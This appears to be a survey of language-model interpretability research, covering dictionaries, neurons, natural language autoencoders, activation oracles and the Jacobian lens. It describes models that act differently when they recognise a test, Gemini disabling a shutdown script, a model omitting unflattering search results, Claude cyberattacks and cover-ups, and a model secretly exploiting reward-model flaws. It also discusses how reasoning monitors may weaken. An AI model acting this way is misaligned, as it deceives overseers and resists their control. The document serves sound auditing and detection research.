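Behavioural tests had already shown the misbehaviour. Researchers used the features to form a hypothesis about why narrow training had such a broad effect. They proposed that the model had learned to imitate bad characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad code strengthened that imitation in general. A researcher would have had trouble writing a probe for this in advance.

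A simpler method can find a direction that controls the behaviour. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared average activations on aligned and misaligned answers in a smaller open model, and found that removing the resulting direction greatly reduced the misbehaviour. But this method needs answers that someone has already sorted, and it doesn't describe the direction it finds. The persona feature came with examples that people could read, so its advantage over the simpler method was in explaining the behaviour more than in controlling it.

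### Features in audits of Claude

Anthropic has also used features to audit models before release. The best-documented case is the 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this audit as its main example of useful work on a model's internals.

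Anthropic's system card for Sonnet, the safety report that accompanies its release, compares features at different stages of training. On the misalignment tests, features for fake or suspicious content were among those that had strengthened. This was useful evidence that Sonnet recognised the tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Sonnet also sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, so the features weren't the only evidence.

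Anthropic's researchers suppressed that suspicion to find out how the model would behave without it. The best tool for this was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda (2025), who leads a team at DeepMind, describes the idea in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as subtracting the activations on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user" from those on one like "you're in a test". When the researchers steered Sonnet away from this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%. The features had helped to show what training had changed, but once the researchers could name the concept, a much simpler method was better at manipulating it.

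The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test with fabricated search results in which the model left unflattering claims about Anthropic out of its answer. Features related to deception were active at the time, which is some evidence that the omission wasn't simple carelessness. It doesn't establish intent, because a deception feature might also be active when a model suspects that the search results themselves are a trick.

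Both accounts come from the company that built the models, and outsiders can't inspect the dictionaries. Unlike the auditing game, these cases have no known correct answer. More recent audits have added other tools, including natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic used these autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6.

Sometimes an audit needs no access to activations. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

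### Why DeepMind changed course

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team would do less basic research on sparse autoencoders. They wrote that the probing result was not enough to justify this by itself, but that other groups had found similar failures in steering and in removing dangerous knowledge. They argued that if the method were a large advance, it would have been easier to find tasks where it beat simple alternatives. They still expected it to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

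In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It said that progress had been disappointing, that dictionaries' reconstruction error showed no sign of going away, and that existing techniques struggled with long chains of reasoning and with models that act over many steps. The team added that newer models had begun to show behaviour, such as recognising when they were being tested, that researchers could previously only speculate about.

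Under the new approach, each project needs an objective task to test whether it is working, and researchers try prompting, probes and steering before anything more complicated. The team regrets how it spent much of 2024, when it judged autoencoders by sparsity and reconstruction error. Lowering the error was measurable progress, but nobody could say how low it needed to be or what an improvement would let anyone do.

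The same month, the team released Gemma Scope 2. The release can be reconciled with the new strategy, which rejects dictionaries as the route to full understanding but keeps them as a tool for exploration. Nanda says they are "actually pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows the concept. Most of the evidence above fits this division, but it is stronger for detection, which has many controlled comparisons, than for discovery, which has a handful of successful cases and little record of failed attempts.

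### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done more than any other to promote full decomposition, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction. Its applied work focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

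Reading a model's written reasoning, the method that solved the Gemini case, may become less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning does become less reliable, monitors that read activations would matter more, although the detection results suggest that many of them should be linear probes.

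Claude and other systems have recently carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. This task is closer to the auditing game than to the probing benchmarks, so features may still be useful, even though a complete dictionary is no longer the team's main goal.

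DeepMind's argument is mostly about where an additional researcher would do the most good, and Lindsey's is mostly about urgent problems. Neither argues that models are impossible to understand in full, and both could be right even if full decomposition eventually succeeds.

### The case for continuing

DeepMind's argument relies on the idea that a method that will eventually give deep understanding should already be useful for something new. This may not be true for every goal. One original hope for decomposition was to inspect a model completely enough to rule out hidden deception. A probe can't do that because it only detects what it was trained to detect, and an incomplete dictionary can't do it either. The dictionary's failure on today's tasks is therefore weak evidence of how useful a complete one would be.

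A related objection is that judging research by near-term tasks discourages fundamental discoveries. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict a theory's practical effects before inventing it. The post concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and that the team disagrees about how much of it to do. But it argues that the field probably has too much of this work, because researchers already find it attractive.

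*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that task performance and understanding are hard to pursue together in practice, because researchers tend to focus on task scores and neglect understanding. Its example is natural language autoencoders, whose explanations can be invented and are hard to trace to particular parts of an activation. The warning is fair for tools that work for unknown reasons, but sparse autoencoder researchers had the same problem when they spent years trying to reduce reconstruction error.

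The case for ambitious work is therefore stronger than the case for making current dictionaries larger. The 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many London boroughs, and part of the reconstruction error in open models did not shrink as dictionaries grew. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers behind the 113-data-set study, says it is reasonable for anyone with a promising idea to pursue a more ambitious form of sparse autoencoder, but distinguishes this from believing that current ones work well. Smith and colleagues recommend studying why dictionaries fail, and mention Matryoshka training as an encouraging example.

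Complete understanding may not require a dictionary either. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata is optimistic about achieving it because he thinks researchers can study a network's own neurons directly.

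## Whether neurons can be read without a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders require researchers to study a model through a second network. Researchers accepted this because individual neurons seemed too tangled to study, and in 2024 descriptions of features were clearly better than descriptions of neurons. But in October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in the Anthropic Fellows Program argued that the neurons of current language models are readable. Using neurons requires no extra training, leaves no reconstruction error, and avoids the concern that a second dictionary might contain different features.

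### What a gated neuron computes

A ReLU neuron has one list of input weights, and its activation is never negative. Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use SwiGLU neurons, which have two lists. The neuron takes one reading of the activation x along its gate weights g and another along its input weights u, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed list of output weights. Some invented readings show what the gate does:

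| Gate reading (g · x) | Input reading (u · x) | Activation (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

When the gate is open, the neuron can add w or subtract it, and the two can serve different functions. A description based only on the highest activations would miss the negative ones. Cammarata therefore counts each sign separately, as a "pole" of the neuron.

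The output weights also matter because they limit the neuron to moving the residual stream along one line, in either direction, whatever text activates it. Two inputs that seem unrelated may have the neuron's effect in common.

### The argument that superposition was a misdiagnosis

Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image recognition network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that nothing in the network reads that combination. This was the only such circuit they published, and he knows of no other with the right structure.

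A more famous neuron in the same network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The last layer of InceptionV1 was a bigger problem, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret.

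He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, and the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the explanation, a network with too few neurons should have combined unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

This is the best evidence in the essay, because the retraining changed the architecture and little else. It shows that an ordinary design flaw can make neurons look uninterpretable. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more facts than an image classifier does. The older evidence from vision is consistent with both superposition and a bad architecture. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image network, the directions of greatest variation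 gave more complete and interpretable explanations than the most important neurons.

Cammarata's main idea about language models is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect new patterns related to its earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic, although each step was a reasonable extension of the one before.

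From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata says these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. A neuron that responds to the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He would count these as related, but a stricter judge might not.

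*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with the neurons. A neuron can therefore respond to more than one concept even when there is no superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts, with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). There is no superposition, because two concepts fit in two dimensions, but the first neuron has the same activation for either concept. A researcher would have to look at both neurons to tell the concepts apart.

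Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and other researchers said it is no more than that. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Nanda found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

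### Keeping only the strongest neurons

On November 10, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. In this model, each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token.

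The experts that the router chooses in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations per layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. By the rough conversion between loss and compute used earlier for GPT-4, that is like losing about half of the training compute, compared with nine tenths for GPT-4's autoencoder. The comparison favors neurons, though, because the GPT-4 test replaced the whole residual stream at one point, while this one changed only what the experts add to it.

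Some of the damage is also not visible in the average. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those in the bottom row of the table above, where both readings are negative. Some very weak activations apparently matter more for reasoning than one would expect from the 2.9% figure.

A reply published on November 28 found that the result looks different on other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rose steeply. The same happened in the other families of dense models, which have one ordinary MLP per layer:

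| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's original test left the shared expert untouched, so the Qwen model actually kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when that expert's neurons are counted. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. This still supports the finding that a minority of neurons does most of the computation, but 286,000 neurons is a lot to read for a single token.

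### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues then asked what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes", or computational roles. Two topics can belong to the same mode if the model handles them the same way. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. A Colorado neuron, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

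To describe the neurons, they used AI agents that could run experiments instead of only reading a fixed set of examples. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict from the description whether the neuron is active in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description | Recovers 73% of the damage that could be restored |
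| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than anything in 10 billion tokens |

The simulation test is the most demanding of these because the activations predicted from the description must be accurate enough on each token to replace the neuron's own. The simulated activations undo about 73% of the recoverable damage from switching off a neuron, but this figure covers only the range where the neuron is strongly active.

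The 95% is less impressive, since random passages are easy to reject. The writing test shows that the agents understood something about what activates the neurons, and that 10 billion tokens of text did not contain the neurons' strongest triggers. The second finding gives some support to a complaint in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). The post calls for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, because an explanation of a model is most useful in unfamiliar situations.

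Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines, which are essential because even random directions can seem to have a theme, as the BERT experiment showed. The paper's headline figures come without the matching baseline figure, so they alone don't show how much better neurons are than random directions.

Goodfire's results come from one mixture-of-experts model, and the router may account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If the router sends only legal text to an expert, for example, that expert's neurons will seem selective for legal text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

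### One neuron for two Johns

The Anthropic Fellows study looked mainly at outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons by what they contribute to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. Their opening example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John).

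An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron's sign is also easy to get wrong if one reads only its output weights, w. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it always subtracts w, and "John" lies in the direction −w.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, a tool for identifying the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure depends on the lens's accuracy. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that noisy positions in the text corrupt the average used to compute the lens, so the lens may sometimes miss a second concept.

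They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If neurons in different layers write in nearly the same coordinates, a researcher can group them by what they add, without training anything. This could help with concepts that several MLPs build up together, which are one reason for training cross-layer transcoders.

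Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons using their descriptions, top passages and lens readings. As detectors of harmful text, the chosen neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, which is a better result than features had in AxBench, although the tests differ. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

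### Polysemantic under another name?

The John neuron shows both what the new studies explain and what they redefine. An auditor who sees it active learns that the model is about to deal with someone or something called John, but not whether the user is asking about the Bible or about cracking passwords, which is the difference a safety team would care about. The neuron is still polysemantic by the older definition, which is based on what activates a neuron.

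Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and argue for judging a neuron by whether its few roles have a short description. That is a reasonable standard for understanding a circuit, because later layers receive the same "John" in both cases and must get the context from other neurons. But a researcher then has to read those other neurons too, and a group of neurons that together identify one context is close to what a feature is meant to be. Cammarata himself calls it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

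*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) built each feature from neurons that tend to be active together. These features steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than autoencoder features did, and related concepts shared some of the same groups of neurons. The results suggest that a model's own neurons are useful for interpreting it, but they don't support reading neurons one at a time.

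Facts are also spread across many neurons. In the Fellows study, it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so Shone and Dunlap call facts distributed but still readable. This is useful for studying how the model recalls a fact, but less helpful for deleting it. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

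Only the MLP layers have neurons. Attention determines which earlier token information is copied from, and a list of MLP neurons can't explain that selection by itself. The residual stream has no preferred axes, and it is also where space is most limited. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 1.3 million neurons write to a stream with a few thousand entries.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. One argument is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer live components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, the neuron studies challenge transcoders, which replace MLPs, much more than they challenge the dictionaries for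 Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which decompose the residual stream.

### A fair test against dictionaries

The 2024 comparisons used the same simple kind of description for neurons and features, while the 2026 studies used much better tools on neurons and concentrated on their strongest effects. So the 95% for Qwen's neurons can't be compared with the 2024 detection scores for features. In a fair test, the same agents would describe the neurons in one model's MLPs (each pole separately), the features of a transcoder for those MLPs, and random directions. Scoring would need to include weak activations and passages that nearly fit the description.

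The more important measurement is how many units are needed to reproduce the MLPs' output. Keeping every neuron reproduces it exactly, which no transcoder can do. But the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has only about 235 active features per token, compared with 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma. These counts come from different models, and the transcoder is far less accurate than the full set of neurons, so they only show how large the difference might be.

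If a transcoder needed nearly as many active features as neurons to reach the same loss, there would be little reason to train one. If it needed a hundredth as many, the model's neurons would be working in combinations worth treating as units, however readable each neuron is. Researchers could then give either the neurons or the features to auditors who don't know what is wrong with a model, and see which set helps them find the cause more often. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. inneratom-ai plan a smaller step, a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

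## Translating activations into text and vocabulary

Researchers have to describe features and neurons in a separate step, but two methods Anthropic published in 2026 produce words directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) generates a short description of one activation, and the Jacobian lens ranks the words an activation tends to make the model output.

### From activation to text and back

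Nobody has a correct description of an activation to check a generated one against. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a second model could rebuild the activation from the description.

They start with two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with the activation h inserted in place of one token's vector, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description and outputs a new vector, AR(z). Training adjusts both copies to lower the loss:

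L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on the reconstruction error. The verbaliser chooses separate words, which gradients cannot pass through, so it learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with lower error more likely. In the released versions, the activation and its reconstruction both have length 1, so the squared error is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If three descriptions lead to similarities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, their errors are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and training favours the third.

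Without training, the two copies of the model produce nonsense, because the verbaliser has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both copies on these summaries raised the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

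The loss doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two copies could develop a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests the copies hadn't done so.

The final scores aren't directly comparable to the similar figure of at least 65% for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, because variance explained depends on how the activations vary, which differs with the model, layer, text and scaling. A fair comparison would need both methods to rebuild the same activations. The score also doesn't reliably rank NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than those for two Haiku models, but did best on four of five tests of what an NLA's descriptions reveal.

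### Evidence from Claude Opus 4.6

Researchers had already found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Then they added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation:

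h′ = h + α‖h‖ × (AR(edited) − AR(original)) / ‖AR(edited) − AR(original)‖

Here α sets the strength of the edit. The edit worked about half the time, with Claude ending the line in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house.

Adding a direction for "mouse" might make Claude say "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Claude almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. But Claude's original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface.

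The most convincing case involves a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. When one user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., Claude replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA.

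Claude's unspoken suspicion of being tested is harder to verify. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes descriptions of activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and counts the transcript as suspicious if any description treats the situation as a test. It found suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where Claude never voiced it, and on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure was under 1% for real conversations. The researchers also rewrote eleven tests to make the prompts more realistic, and the figure fell or stayed the same on each one.

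These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate on real conversations suggests false alarms are rarer than that. Sampling can also miss real suspicion. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than Claude's written reasoning did.

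### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the Claude model from the earlier auditing game, a model that secretly exploits flaws in reward models. An AI agent investigated this Claude model and won if it showed that the model had learned about these flaws as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

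Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Agents found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. The NLA added nothing when agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the planted documents. In that case, searching worked well by itself.

The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it inherited what that model had learned about the flaws. Its output may reflect this as well as the activation. An auditor looking for a hidden objective can still use the output as a clue, but it is weaker evidence of what the model was representing at that moment.

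### Right themes and wrong details

NLA descriptions often include invented details (confabulations). For example, the description for the rabbit couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contains no such line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the NLA's descriptions with the source text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean royal records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Removing a true claim generally made the reconstruction worse than removing a false one did, but this pattern was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

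Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source. Another test asked it to use the description to pick the real continuation of the text from ten options:

| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of description they take up | Right continuation picked |
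|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

The claim test is strict for a tool meant to reveal unspoken thoughts. If a description correctly said that the model suspected it was being tested, that claim would count as unsupported unless the source mentioned a test. But some errors are simply made up. One description called a man Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, though the source gave his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell.

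Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs themselves. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative, but unsupported claims also became more common, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of such claims.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this is a basic problem with the method, because rebuilding an activation shows only that the text identifies it. Suppose a verbaliser always names the same wrong king for passages about one dynasty. The reconstructor can learn that this name indicates the dynasty and rebuild the activation well, even though the name is wrong.

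The loss can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but left and right average to zero, so the best guess is still zero and the expected squared error is the same as with no description. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, so "horizontal" can help it choose between nearby candidates. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

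In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model as a judge to reward true claims directly. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, but using it only for the final 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate. Simply training for longer did not have the same effect. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps, but by step 500 the descriptions revealed less about the methods Qwen3-8B was using on maths problems, even though reconstruction was still improving.

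Their results also show that the descriptions can contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, so the results only show an advantage over Qwen's own answers. In another independent test, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. For most of the fine-tuned models, this revealed the secret word the model was hiding.

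Predicting behaviour seems harder. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which NLAs and several other activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the prompt contains placeholder tokens for one or more activations, followed by a question. The training tasks include answering yes-or-no questions and predicting nearby text.

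An oracle is convenient when a researcher knows what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether Claude thinks a user is Russian could guess without reading the activation, whereas the NLA mentioned Russian unprompted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also invented answers, which were harder to recognise than an NLA's inventions.

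Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared ways to tell when an oracle's answer is reliable. Having the oracle score each answer from a list gave higher accuracy and a better measure of confidence than letting it answer freely, but an auditor often can't list the possible answers in advance. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, because an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

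### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no second language model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. For each prompt, these slopes form a matrix called a Jacobian. They averaged it over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

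J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then use the model's own final step, which scores every token in its vocabulary:

token scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

W_U is the model's output matrix, and norm is its usual rescaling. Suppose moving an activation by 0.1 in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one context and 0.1 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, which average to 2. Ignoring the rescaling, an activation of strength 4 in that direction adds 8 to the score for "spider". Averaging picks out words that the activation tends to promote across many contexts, even if the model isn't about to say them. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and works poorly in earlier layers.

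On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

The lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail test. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which Sonnet stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Recognising the test was therefore one reason Sonnet behaved well, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs.

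In the model with the planted reward-model objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even on simple arithmetic questions. Neither appeared in a comparison model without the objective. Such words would be a useful warning sign, but the researchers already knew to look for them.

The lens reads only part of an activation. The directions it identifies as active account for at most about 10% of the variance, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. When Claude wrapped text to a fixed width, it used character counts that did not appear in the lens. The counts did appear when someone asked for the line's length.

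In October, Anthropic described a refinement called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. These weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens also uses a different method for tracing effects backwards and filters out misleading tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in Anthropic's tests it showed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

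### When the lens and the text disagree

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave an auditing agent either NLA descriptions or lens readings for six Opus 4.6 transcripts. The agent did about equally well with both on four transcripts. In the Russian case, the lens showed nothing specifically Russian before "vodka", so the agent rejected a claim that the NLA supported. We can't use the benchmark to decide which tool was right, because its answers came from the NLA study. The champagne experiment favours the NLA, since Claude still chose Russian without the vodka clue.

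The methods agreed more closely on suspicion of being tested. A score based on the lens readings for "fictional" and "simulation" was higher for a token the NLA had flagged than for an unflagged one about 85% of the time.

### What each method gives up

| Method | Stable units | Work per activation | Ways to check a reading | Relations between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A fixed set of features | One pass through a small network | Read a feature's examples, change its strength | Only if a feature represents the relation |
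| NLA | None, since the text varies | About 500 generated tokens | Compare with the source, edit and steer | Yes, in sentences |
| Activation oracle | None | One answer per question | Reword the question, score listed answers | Yes, if asked |
| Jacobian lens | The model's vocabulary | One matrix multiplication per layer, then token scores | Swap or remove token directions | No |

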